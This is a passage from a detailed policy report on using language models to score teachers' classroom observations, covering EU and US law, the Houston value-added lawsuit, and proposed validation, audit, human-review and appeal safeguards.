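These duties require informing teachers but not getting their agreement. Existing national duties to consult workers still apply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 92* page. The minimum period for keeping logs could also be too short. If a lesson scored in October counted toward a contract decision in June, a school that kept logs for six months would have deleted the record before the teacher could contest the decision. But the Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is an argument for keeping the logs longer.

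Article 86, quoted on RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* page, will also give teachers a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the teacher must believe it harms her health, safety or rights. The employer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A teacher could learn that a model's score of 2 for Quality of Feedback lowered her rating, but the article doesn't clearly entitle her to know why the model gave that score.

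Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their designs change significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their designs don't change. A state school with an older product might therefore have until 2030, while a private school might never have to comply if its product stays the same.

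The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives its starting date as August 2, 2026. The Omnibus left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a teacher who asked for an explanation today could face an argument over whether any system counts as high-risk yet.

Until the new duties begin, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives teachers some protection. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The restriction would normally not apply when a principal really considers the evidence before deciding.

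Zahra Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who studied the Act's treatment of workplace AI, argues that a law based on product safety doesn't adequately address the unequal power between employers and workers. She recommends additional rules for particular sectors. Her argument applies to classroom observation, where a teacher may know that a score is wrong but hesitate to challenge the principal who will decide on her contract.

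### The ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers classrooms on both grounds.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the ban probably doesn't cover a model that rates Positive Climate from a transcript. Using a model to infer irritation from a recording of the teacher's voice could be illegal, even if the school used the result only for coaching.

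This limits the use of a teacher's voice to judge tone, which a transcript leaves out and which could make scores more accurate. A developer in the EU can still use sound to identify speakers or measure pauses, but would need to show that the system doesn't use it to infer feelings. Head-up rates, like those some Chinese universities collect, are a less certain case. Counting the faces turned toward a lecturer doesn't necessarily infer an emotion, but labeling those students "interested" might.

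### The Houston value-added case

The closest American precedent concerns value-added scores rather than classroom observation scores. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many teachers with EVAAS, a value-added system owned by the software company SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on the district's use of EVAAS in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). Student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and for 30% the year after.

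SAS estimated how much a teacher's students had gained compared with the state average and converted the estimate into an index:

index = estimated value-added / standard error

A teacher with an index below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. Suppose two teachers' classes both fell 4 points short. If the standard error was 1.9 for one teacher and 2.1 for the other, their indexes would be −2.1 and −1.9, and only the first would get the lowest rating.

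In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective and judged principals partly on progress toward that goal. The departure rate among those teachers rose from 20% in the 2011–12 school year to 25% in 2013–14. The district said it never dismissed anyone on the scores alone, but the judge found that its records indicated otherwise.

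The Houston Federation of Teachers and nine teachers sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law. Courts treat a public school teacher's job as property while a contract protects it. Before dismissing such a teacher, a district must explain the reason in enough detail for her to show any error.

Houston's teachers couldn't check their scores. SAS, the company that calculated them, kept its formulas and code secret, even from the district, which never checked the scores or had anyone else check them. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would have, and still couldn't reproduce the scores. If someone found a mistake, the district wouldn't promptly correct it, because SAS would have had to rerun the analysis for everyone at the district's expense. The new analysis could also have changed other teachers'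 scores, a problem Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith called "house-of-cards fragility".

Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after positive drug tests. A laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the samples couldn't be retested. The appeals court decided that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough and that the controllers had a right to test the evidence themselves. Smith concluded that teachers needed a similar opportunity. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district couldn't use scores based on them to dismiss teachers without due process.

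The teachers lost their other claims. They argued that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational way to judge teachers, but the constitutional test for rationality is very easy to pass, and Smith wrote that it lets governments use "blunt tools". He also rejected claims that the system was unconstitutionally vague and violated equal protection.

As part of their equal protection claim, the plaintiffs alleged that the district had supervisors align their classroom observation ratings with the value-added scores. The district denied having such a policy. Smith found that the facts were in dispute but that the practice wouldn't violate equal protection even if it existed. If the allegation was true, the human ratings that were supposed to balance the algorithm partly depended on its scores.

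The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as grounds for termination. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the restriction applies as long as a teacher is "unable to independently test or challenge the score". The district also agreed to form a panel of administrators and faculty to recommend changes to appraisals. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

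### Applying the Houston reasoning to language models

If a district dismissed a contracted teacher because a vendor's secret model scored her lessons below a cutoff, it would have much the same problem as Houston. The teacher couldn't check her score without knowing what the model received and how the vendor turned its output into a rating. If the vendor had since replaced the model, the score might be impossible to reproduce.

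A language model is harder to check than EVAAS in one way. Smith defined an accurate score as one the vendor had calculated correctly, by its own method and from the right data. EVAAS has one correct answer by that definition, so a second calculation can reveal a mistake. A generative model may give the same lesson a 2 on one run and a 3 on the next without a software error, and due process law has not settled which score should count.

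In other ways, a teacher scored by AI would be better off than the Houston teachers were. Her score usually wouldn't depend on anyone else's, so the district could have one lesson rescored cheaply. She could compare the transcript with the rubric, point out a question the model missed, or have a trained rater score the recording. A district that gave her the transcript, rubric and recording would have a stronger defense than Houston had, even if the model stayed secret.

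A human evaluator would strengthen the district's position further. Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal can cross-examine the witnesses against her. If the principal testified that he had watched the lesson and rated it himself, a court might see the model's score as minor evidence. Houston similarly argued that a hearing officer could ignore the value-added scores, but Smith didn't believe it because official policy put so much weight on them. Without such a policy, a teacher would find it much harder to prove that the principal had just followed the software.

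The ruling is less useful to teachers who challenge decisions about pay. Smith discussed a Tennessee case in which a federal court found that teachers had no protected property interest in performance bonuses. If a Texas court took the same view of Teacher Incentive Allotment money, a teacher who missed a designation by one rating might have no due process claim, even with thousands of dollars a year at stake.

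Evidence that scores are invalid might not be enough to win in court either. One of the Houston teachers' own experts conceded that EVAAS scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results. Teachers challenging a generative model could make a stronger argument by citing Hardy and Kim's finding that the models' scores were negatively correlated with value-added scores. But a court would ask only whether officials could rationally have believed that the scores would help.

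Smith's opinion also doesn't bind other courts. The Fourteenth Amendment restrains only governments, so it doesn't protect teachers in private schools. Some state courts have demanded more. According to the National Education Policy Center, a New Mexico judge prohibited consequences for individual teachers until the state could prove that its evaluation system was reliable, valid and fair.

### State rules on automated employment decisions

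The federal government no longer has a strong policy on how states evaluate teachers. *The sizzle and fizzle of teacher evaluation in the United States* (Gitomer and Marshall, 2023) reports that more than 40 states had adopted new evaluation policies by 2013, encouraged by a $4.35 billion federal program. By 2015, the federal government had stopped making teacher evaluation a condition of funding. Rules on AI scores therefore vary by state.

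An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, covers employers' use of AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline, discharge and tenure. Employers must notify workers of that use, and they violate the law if the AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even if they did not intend it. Hardy's method, which estimates bias separately for Black and White teachers, could provide relevant evidence in such a case. But a single school may have too few Black teachers to show whether a difference in scores is due to bias.

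California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply existing discrimination law to systems that make employment decisions or help people make them, so an employer can't avoid them by having a manager approve the output. Employers must keep related records for four years, much longer than the EU's minimum for logs.

Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, with a narrower law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. Proskauer's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to check any tools they use in decisions about promotion, pay or performance management.

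The replacement drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. Under the new law, a person who gets an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. But EPIC, a privacy group, points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many organizations are exempt and only the attorney general can enforce the law. The right to correct data may also be of limited use to a teacher. She could ask to have a transcript corrected if it attributed a student's mistake to her, but a low score for her questioning of students is a judgment, and the employer could deny that it is inaccurate data.

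### Laws that require a human evaluator

State education law often protects teachers more directly than AI law does. The Illinois School Code requires evaluators to complete state training, and evaluation plans must have the evaluator personally observe the teacher in the classroom. A school there can't replace that visit with a model's scores.

These requirements, like the Texas rule that a human appraiser must make the final decision, don't specify what the evaluator may read before rating a teacher. If an Illinois principal watched a lesson and then copied a model's suggested rating, the evaluation would still include a qualified evaluator and a classroom visit.

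### Student records and consent to recording

A lesson recording also contains information about children. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, a federal law, protects records that relate directly to a student and that a school or its contractor maintains, which could include a recording of a child struggling with fractions.

Schools can share such records with a vendor without parents' consent if the vendor does work that school employees would otherwise do, the school directly controls how the vendor uses the records, and the vendor uses them only for the agreed purpose. Under these conditions, it would be hard to justify using identifiable recordings to train a product for other schools. The law protects students and parents but gives teachers no right to see or challenge a score calculated from the recording.

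Laws on recording vary. Federal wiretapping law generally permits a recording if one participant in the conversation consents. California's Education Code requires the consent of both the teacher and the principal before anyone uses a recording device in a classroom.

Texas generally requires a parent's written consent to record a child, with an exception for purposes related to regular classroom instruction. Recording a lesson to coach the teacher fits the exception fairly well, but recording it to score the teacher for a pay award is harder to fit, because the recording is then used for a personnel decision. Permission that a district obtained to record for coaching also may not cover evaluation.

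### Union policies and bargaining

Both large US teachers' unions have taken positions on AI. In 2024, delegates of the National Education Association adopted a policy statement that opposes basing high-stakes decisions on AI analysis alone. Its wording would allow a model's score to count alongside other evidence, but leaves open how much weight the score could have. Rob Weil, who runs the American Federation of Teachers' AI academy, considers any use of AI to evaluate teachers premature.

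A union's policy on AI binds a school district only if it is written into the district's contract with the union. California law makes evaluation procedures a subject of bargaining, so a union there can negotiate limits on AI and file a grievance if a principal breaks them. Texas prohibits collective bargaining by public employees, so its teachers can't negotiate such limits, even though a single observation rating can affect their pay for five years.

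The Houston settlement shows what an agreement can achieve and how much its wording matters. It bars terminations based on value-added scores that teachers can't independently test, but it doesn't mention scores from classroom observation. The same condition would work well for a language model's score. It would do little about a chatbot that only drafted the evaluation, because there would be no separate score to test.

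A contract that prohibited AI from "determining" a rating would have the same weakness as the Texas rule. If a chatbot's draft convinced a principal to enter a 2, he could still truthfully say that he chose the rating. Unless a law or contract required him to disclose the draft, the teacher might never know to ask for it.

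## Safeguards proposed before high-stakes use

The law leaves most technical questions about AI scores to the district that uses them, but professional testing standards are more specific. The main set is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The 2014 edition covers scores that people or computers give to essays and other complex work. The standards are voluntary and deal mostly with tests, but scoring a lesson raises many of the same problems.

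*Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (2021) draws on these standards and 15 other sources to set out ten rules. Wood, Yao and colleagues wrote it for the testing company ACT, and most of its evidence comes from scoring students' writing.

### A written purpose

Under the testing standards, validation starts with a statement of what the scores mean and their intended use. A district might write that a teacher's average for Quality of Feedback over four recorded lessons will help a coach choose what to work on, and that only the teacher and the coach will see it. Using the same average in contract decisions would require a different statement and different evidence.

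In a similar example from the standards, evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course doesn't show that its scores are valid for evaluating teachers. If a district uses scores in a way the developer didn't support, it has to supply the evidence itself. A district that bought a coaching app and used it to rate staff couldn't rely on the vendor's coaching studies.

Hardy and Kim would ask "Accurate for what, and by what evidence?" rather than whether a model is accurate enough. A statement of purpose as vague as "supporting growth and accountability" would permit almost any use, which makes their question impossible to answer. The statement has to name the items, the decision, the weight of the score and the prohibited uses.

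### Validation on local lessons, item by item

Standard 2.8 calls for reliability data on local scoring when samples are large enough. Good results elsewhere don't remove the need for local data. Hardy cautions that his encoder models have not been shown to generalize beyond US elementary mathematics, so a high school that wanted to score history lessons would have almost no evidence to start from.

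Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, describe a procedure that a district could adapt. They asked aspiring principals in Tennessee how they would hire teachers, then had trained people and six language models score the answers. Their workflow has four stages:

1. Write a rubric with instructions and scored examples for each item.
2. Set aside a quarter of the answers for refining the prompt, and keep the rest for the test.
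3. Score the rest with several models and several kinds of prompt, running each one repeatedly.
4. Check whether the models followed the instructions, how their scores were distributed, how well they matched human scores and how much they varied between runs.

The best models often agreed with the average human score more closely than the human scorers agreed with one another. Agreement was higher on concrete items, such as which job candidate the person preferred, than on the quality of the person's reasoning. But the written answers averaged 49 words and the spoken ones 253, while a lesson transcript has thousands, so the procedure should transfer to lessons better than the results. Rubin and Grissom tested only whether a model could replace their human scorers, so they make no claim about validity.

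A district would want to know how many lessons people must score for the comparison. Rubin and Grissom found that scoring 6% to 15% of the written answers gave an agreement figure within 10% of that for the full test set. But they averaged the results of 50 random samples of each size, and a district would draw only one, so their finding could mislead a district on a tight budget. In their test set, 15% is about 21 answers. If 21 pairs of scores had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.56 to 0.92. A district that found a correlation of 0.4 in 100 lessons would have an interval from 0.22 to 0.55.

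Wood and colleagues also list numerical limits from earlier work on automated scoring. The table applies three of them to Fong and colleagues' results from Hong Kong kindergartens.

| Test | Limit | Emotional Support | Classroom Organization | Instructional Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between human and model averages, in standard deviations | at most 0.15 | 1.34 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Human standard deviation divided by the model's | 0.67 to 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
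| Correlation | at least 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

GPT-5's scores for Classroom Organization easily pass the first two tests, because they had about the same average and spread as the raters' scores. But GPT-5 gave high scores to different lessons than the raters did. A vendor could truthfully report that its product matched trained raters' averages even if the product was nearly useless for comparing teachers.

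Another limit is that the weighted kappa between the model and a human rater may be at most 0.10 lower than the kappa between two human raters. If two raters have a kappa of 0.32 on an item and the model has a kappa of 0.22 with them, the model passes this test, but both values are far below the separate minimum of 0.70. A district that used only this test could approve a weak model because its human raters were unreliable.

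### What a correlation of 0.4 means for 300 teachers

Suppose a district with 300 teachers wants to use a model to find the 30 whom human observers would rank lowest. The model's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with human scores, about what GPT-5 achieved on its best domain in Hong Kong. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the model's lowest 30 would include only about 8 of those teachers, compared with 3 on average if the district picked 30 names at random.

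| Teachers the model flags | Human observers' lowest 30: flagged | Human observers' lowest 30: missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 22 |
| 60 | 13 | 17 |
| 150 | 23 | 7 |
| 205 | 27 | 3 |

The model's list of 30 would also include about 7 teachers whom the observers rated above average. If the correlation were 0.2, as it is for Instructional Support, the two lists would share only about 5 names.

Fong and colleagues suggest using AI as a screening tool that directs human attention where it is most needed. Whether this is sensible depends on what happens to the teachers the model doesn't flag. If principals visited only the 30 flagged teachers, they would miss 22 of the 30 teachers observers would rank lowest. To reach 27 of those 30, the district would have to flag about 205 teachers, which would save little compared with visiting everyone.

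Screening makes more sense if every teacher still gets the usual observations and the model only helps decide who gets an extra coaching visit first. Finding 8 of the 30 is better than finding 3, and an unnecessary coaching visit does little harm. The list would be a poor reason to start a dismissal process or put someone on an improvement plan. The district would also have to send observers to a random sample of unflagged teachers to learn how many the model had missed.

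### Checks by teacher and student group

Standard 3.8 calls for evidence that scores are valid for each relevant group, and its commentary applies this to automated scoring. Wood and colleagues cite a limit of 0.10 standard deviations on the average difference between human and automated scores for a group, which is stricter than the limit for everyone together.

Rubin and Grissom tested whether the gaps between groups were different in the models' scores than in people's scores. For example, if people scored White respondents 0.2 points higher on average than other respondents, and a model scored them 0.5 points higher, the model would add 0.3 points to the gap. The differences they found were small and generally not statistically significant. However, about 87% of the participants were White, so the test set probably had fewer than 20 written answers from anyone else, and the study could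 easily have missed a moderate bias.

Most districts would have the same difficulty. Suppose 45 of the 300 teachers are Black, and a person and the model each score one lesson from every teacher. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the person's and the model's average scores for Black teachers would extend about 0.32 standard deviations either way. Reducing that to 0.10 would take lessons from about 460 Black teachers, so a vendor or state agency would have to combine data from many districts.

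The training data can also show where to look for bias. Drimalla's *Ethical Reflections on AI in the Development of a Teacher Dashboard* describes a University of Virginia project that analyzes videos of elementary lessons. About 91% of the teachers in its training videos were White and 5% were African American. First-year teachers in schools with more low-income students were more likely to get low human ratings for how demanding their lessons were. The project published these figures so users would interpret its results cautiously.

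A district could check for bias that the model learned from human scores by comparing the model's scores for the same teacher across different classes, as the Chicago researchers did with human observers.

### Student outcomes and an independent audit

Hardy and Kim recommend comparing a model's scores with what students learned as well as with human scores, as they did in their own study. Their method also compares the model with simple baselines, such as ranking teachers by experience or by the previous year's value-added scores. If a model predicts learning no better than years of experience does, a district has little reason to buy it for that purpose.

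Proposed safeguards also include decision studies before deployment and pilots that look for harm. A district could run the model for a year without showing the scores to evaluators, then check which teachers the scores would have affected and whether other evidence supported those scores.

A single district could rarely determine whether a model's scores are related to student learning. In a district with 300 teachers, perhaps 100 teach a grade and subject with suitable tests. If the model's scores for those 100 had a correlation of 0.18 with value-added, as trained raters' CLASS scores did in earlier research, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.36. Combining data from several districts would narrow the interval, but there would still be no comparable evidence for art or kindergarten teachers, whose students don't take suitable tests.

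An independent audit would test whether the vendor's claims are accurate. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a possible starting point, a draft four-stage method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organizations that want to design their own AI evaluations. The method isn't specific to schools, so an auditor would still have to choose the lessons, items and pass marks.

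Auditors will probably have trouble getting access to a vendor's scoring code. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, a major issue for the current edition was the tension between proprietary algorithms and users' need to evaluate complex technology such as automated essay scoring. An auditor can still learn a good deal without seeing the code, for instance by scoring a lesson twice, removing the students' words, or rewriting a teacher's sentences in another dialect without changing the mathematics. The auditor should use lessons the vendor has never had, which rules out the public NCTE transcripts.

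The usefulness of an audit also depends on who controls the findings and which version of the model was audited. If the vendor pays the auditor and can suppress the findings, a district may see only the favorable ones. Even a thorough audit of last year's model may not apply to this year's.

### A human score before the model's

Wood and colleagues describe two ways to combine human and automated scores in testing. In the more cautious one, the automated score is used only to check the human score. If the two differ by more than a set amount, a second person scores the work, and the final score comes only from people. In the other, the testing program averages the human and automated scores and brings in more people when the two scores differ widely.

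The first arrangement is safer for evaluating teachers because a mistake by the model can trigger a second visit but can't directly change a rating. It works only if the observer records a score before seeing the model's. The software could hide the model's score until the observer submits one, then log any later changes. Hardy's simulation of administrators working with a model assumed that the two scored independently. Standard 1.9 calls for reports on expert judgments to state whether the experts reached them independently.

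Jennifer Lawson, the Michigan technology coordinator, proposes a looser rule, "human in and human out". She told Government Technology that a person should supply the observations and a person should check the result. The check would catch obvious errors, but the reviewer might see the model's rating before forming their own.

Requiring a human score first takes more observer time. Suppose the district sends a second observer whenever the two scores differ by more than one standard deviation. If the scores have a correlation of 0.4 and equal averages and spreads, about 108 of the 300 teachers would need a second observer. The district could raise the limit to save time, but it would miss more disagreements.

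An observer could also get around the rule by pasting her notes into a chatbot before entering the score she is supposed to reach independently. Hardy and Kim describe a "Paradox of Free Advice", in which the people who most need guidance are the least able to judge its quality. A new principal may therefore be more likely to ask a chatbot and less likely to notice a bad answer.

### Disclosing the model and its evidence

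Rob Weil of the National Academy for AI Instruction told Government Technology that "nothing should be in the shadows" when AI is used in teacher evaluation. Wood and colleagues want developers to document how they collected the training data, how people scored it, how they trained the program, how accurate the program is, and how its scores will be combined with human scores.

A teacher scored by a generative model would also need the exact version, the date, the full prompt and the number of runs. Fong and colleagues published their prompts and the hours when GPT-5 scored the lessons. But they used the model through Perplexity, and such a service may add its own instructions, which a district could disclose only if the vendor had shared them.

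NIST has drafted templates for public documentation of AI systems, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). These templates could make products easier to compare, but a teacher who wanted to challenge a score would still need the record for her own lesson.

That record should include the parts of the transcript that support the score. Standard 4.19 calls for a description of what distinguishes each score level, and Standard 6.11 calls for disclosing the basis and limitations of automatically generated interpretations. Together they would cover a chatbot's written comments as well as its numeric score. If the model gave a teacher a score of 1 for remediation, she could look up the cited lines and point out, for example, that she returned to the misconception ten minutes later.

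The cited lines help in judging whether a score is defensible. But given Bueno and colleagues' results, a district shouldn't present them as an explanation of how the model reached that score.

The record could also show how much the score varied between runs. Rubin and Grissom ran each model 10 times, after finding that more runs added little precision. They measured inconsistency with entropy, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1:

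entropy = −(sum of p × ln p) / ln(number of possible scores)

Here p is the share of runs that gave a particular score. If seven of ten runs gave an MQI segment a 2 and three gave it a 1, the entropy would be 0.56. If all ten gave it a 2, the entropy would be 0. People could then rescore the lessons with the highest entropy. Rubin and Grissom prefer entropy to the model's own confidence ratings, because 91% of those ratings for the written answers fell between 0.6 and 1.0.

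A score with low entropy can still be wrong. A model that gave every lesson a 3 for remediation on every run would have an entropy of 0. A district would have to check some consistent scores too.

### Changes to the model

A new model version can score the same lesson differently, so the district would have to repeat its validation before switching. The easiest way is to keep a set of local lessons that trained raters have already scored, score them with both the old and new versions, and compare the two versions' scores on each item and for each group of teachers. The district should do the same after changing the prompt or the speech recognition software.

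Suppose the old version gives the set an average of 3.7 and the new one 3.5. If the district switches in January, a teacher observed in the spring is at a disadvantage compared with one observed in the fall. Subtracting 0.2 from the fall scores would make the averages equal but wouldn't help if the versions ranked teachers differently. Using one version for the whole evaluation year would avoid the problem, as long as the vendor didn't retire that version midyear.

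A new version needs its own evidence. Vendors are likely to present it as an improvement, and it may be one, but Hardy and Kim found that changing the model or prompt didn't reliably bring scores closer to student learning.

### Keeping coaching data separate

In the Virginia project, teachers decide whether and when to upload a lesson and who can see the results. Drimalla presents this as a way to protect teachers' autonomy. A district could go further by keeping coaching and evaluation in separate systems, denying principals access to coaching files, and barring both the district and the vendor from using those files in personnel decisions.

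Lawson's proposal for a "walled garden" would keep classroom data from leaving the district, but it wouldn't stop a principal in the district from opening a coaching report.

Giving teachers control over their coaching data may also protect them less than it seems to. A principal could ask an untenured teacher to share her dashboard, and she might not feel free to refuse. A rule against asking would help, as would a rule that evaluators must disregard coaching data even when a teacher offers it. Without the second rule, teachers with good reports would volunteer them, and evaluators might think less of teachers who didn't.

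### Appeals, monitoring and a rule for stopping

Drimalla recalls an earlier scoring system in Washington, D.C., described in Cathy O'Neil's book on harmful algorithms. Some teachers lost their jobs because of low scores from a statistical model that few people understood, even though other evidence suggested they were good teachers. An appeal would have to give such evidence a real chance to change the outcome.

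In a workable appeal, the teacher would get the recording, transcript, rubric and scoring record. A trained rater from outside the school would score the lesson without seeing the earlier scores. Because one rating of one lesson is unreliable, the appeal should also include other lessons and a second rater. The district should pause the decision until the appeal is decided, since a dismissal is much harder to reverse once someone else has taken the job.

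Appeals can't show how accurate the system is, because teachers whose scores are too high have no reason to appeal, and some whose scores are too low will be afraid to. The district also needs regular monitoring.

Standard 4.20 calls for checks on drift in raters' scoring over time. To check a model, the district could have it rescore the same old lessons every term. If the scores changed, something in the software had probably changed. That test wouldn't detect a faulty new microphone or teachers learning which phrases raise their scores, because the old recordings would stay the same, so trained raters would also have to score a random sample of new lessons. Raters' scoring can drift too, so the district should mix some old lessons into their work.

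Small samples would again be a problem, because the district could detect only large changes from a few spot checks each term. With a correlation of 0.4, it would need about 205 new lessons to estimate the difference between human and model averages to within 0.15 standard deviations.

The district should decide in advance what would make it stop using the model's scores. For example, it could suspend an item if the model's agreement with raters fell more than 0.10 below the raters' agreement with each other, or suspend the whole system if the vendor changed the model without notice. The rule should also require the district to reopen decisions made since the last satisfactory check. The rule is credible only if the district still has enough trained observers to take over. If it cut those jobs to pay for the software, it might keep using scores it no longer trusted.

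### Do these demands hold models to a higher standard than people?

Supporters of automation can reasonably object that few districts ask this much of principals. Strong and colleagues found no published evidence on whether raters agree when using the system that most Texas districts use. Teachers get no record of how tired the principal was or how harshly she scores compared with other principals. If a model has to pass a dozen tests before replacing an untested human system, teachers may be left with the worse system.

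In the studies that Ganimian and colleagues reviewed, one human observation had a median reliability of 0.38, which is roughly the correlation to expect between two such observations. If human observers rated all 300 teachers in the example twice, in separate observations, the two lists of the lowest 30 would therefore share only about 8 names, the same overlap as between the model and the human observers. This comparison slightly favors the model, because GPT-5 and the Hong Kong raters scored the same 15 to 20 minutes, while two human visits normally cover different lessons.

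In 2013 guidelines quoted by Wood and colleagues, the Council of Chief State School Officers and the Association of Test Publishers wrote that AI scoring should meet "the same standards for accuracy and reliability" as human scoring of the same kind of item. The testing standards also require training, monitoring and checks by group for human scorers. Districts don't apply those requirements to principals, which explains much of the apparent double standard for AI and human scoring.

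Evidence on how a model handles dialects may still warrant a stricter standard, because a model that misreads a dialect could affect every teacher in the district who speaks it, while a harsh principal affects one school. However, auditing and correcting one model may be easier than retraining 20 principals.

The best answer is to require the same strength of evidence for the same decision, whether a person or a model gives the score. This helps the case for automation less than its supporters might hope. If finding 8 of 30 is too inaccurate to justify ending someone's contract when a model gives the score, it is also too inaccurate when a principal gives the score after one visit.

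The testing standards may eventually cover this in more detail. The three associations are revising the 2014 edition, and Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents asked for the revision to address AI and automation.

### The view that no safeguard is enough

Some opponents would reject high-stakes use even if a district did all of this. Better tools might answer Weil's objection that AI tools miss the context of a classroom, but opponents can argue that some of that context isn't in the recording at all. Suppose a teacher doesn't press a boy for an answer because she knows his grandfather died that week. A model may score this as a missed opportunity, and a more capable model would make the same mistake if nothing in the recording explained her decision. An outside human observer might make it too, but he could ask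 her about it afterward.

Opponents can also argue that the safeguards don't address the effects of being scored. Drimalla quotes researchers who fear that such systems will become tools for tracking and controlling teachers. Even an accurate, well-audited score could push teachers toward whatever the model rewards. For example, a teacher might avoid a discussion because she thinks it would score badly, and her students would miss it even if she could appeal wrong scores.

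Rubin and Grissom warn against treating model scores as a "shield of objectivity" in high-stakes decisions. Safeguards could make that problem worse, because a principal who wanted to get rid of a teacher could point to the audit, the validation report and the appeal process to make the decision look more scientific than it was.

The district may save little or no time under these safeguards, because people would have to observe every teacher first, revisit about a third of them, validate each new version of the model and hear appeals. The model would only be used to check human ratings.

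Using a model's score to trigger another observation could still be worthwhile. A teacher with an unusually harsh principal might welcome that second source, and a complete ban would remove the option. A district could limit the risk by letting the model trigger a review only when its score was higher than the principal's. Even then, if the bonus pool were fixed, each rating raised by a review could cost another teacher a bonus.
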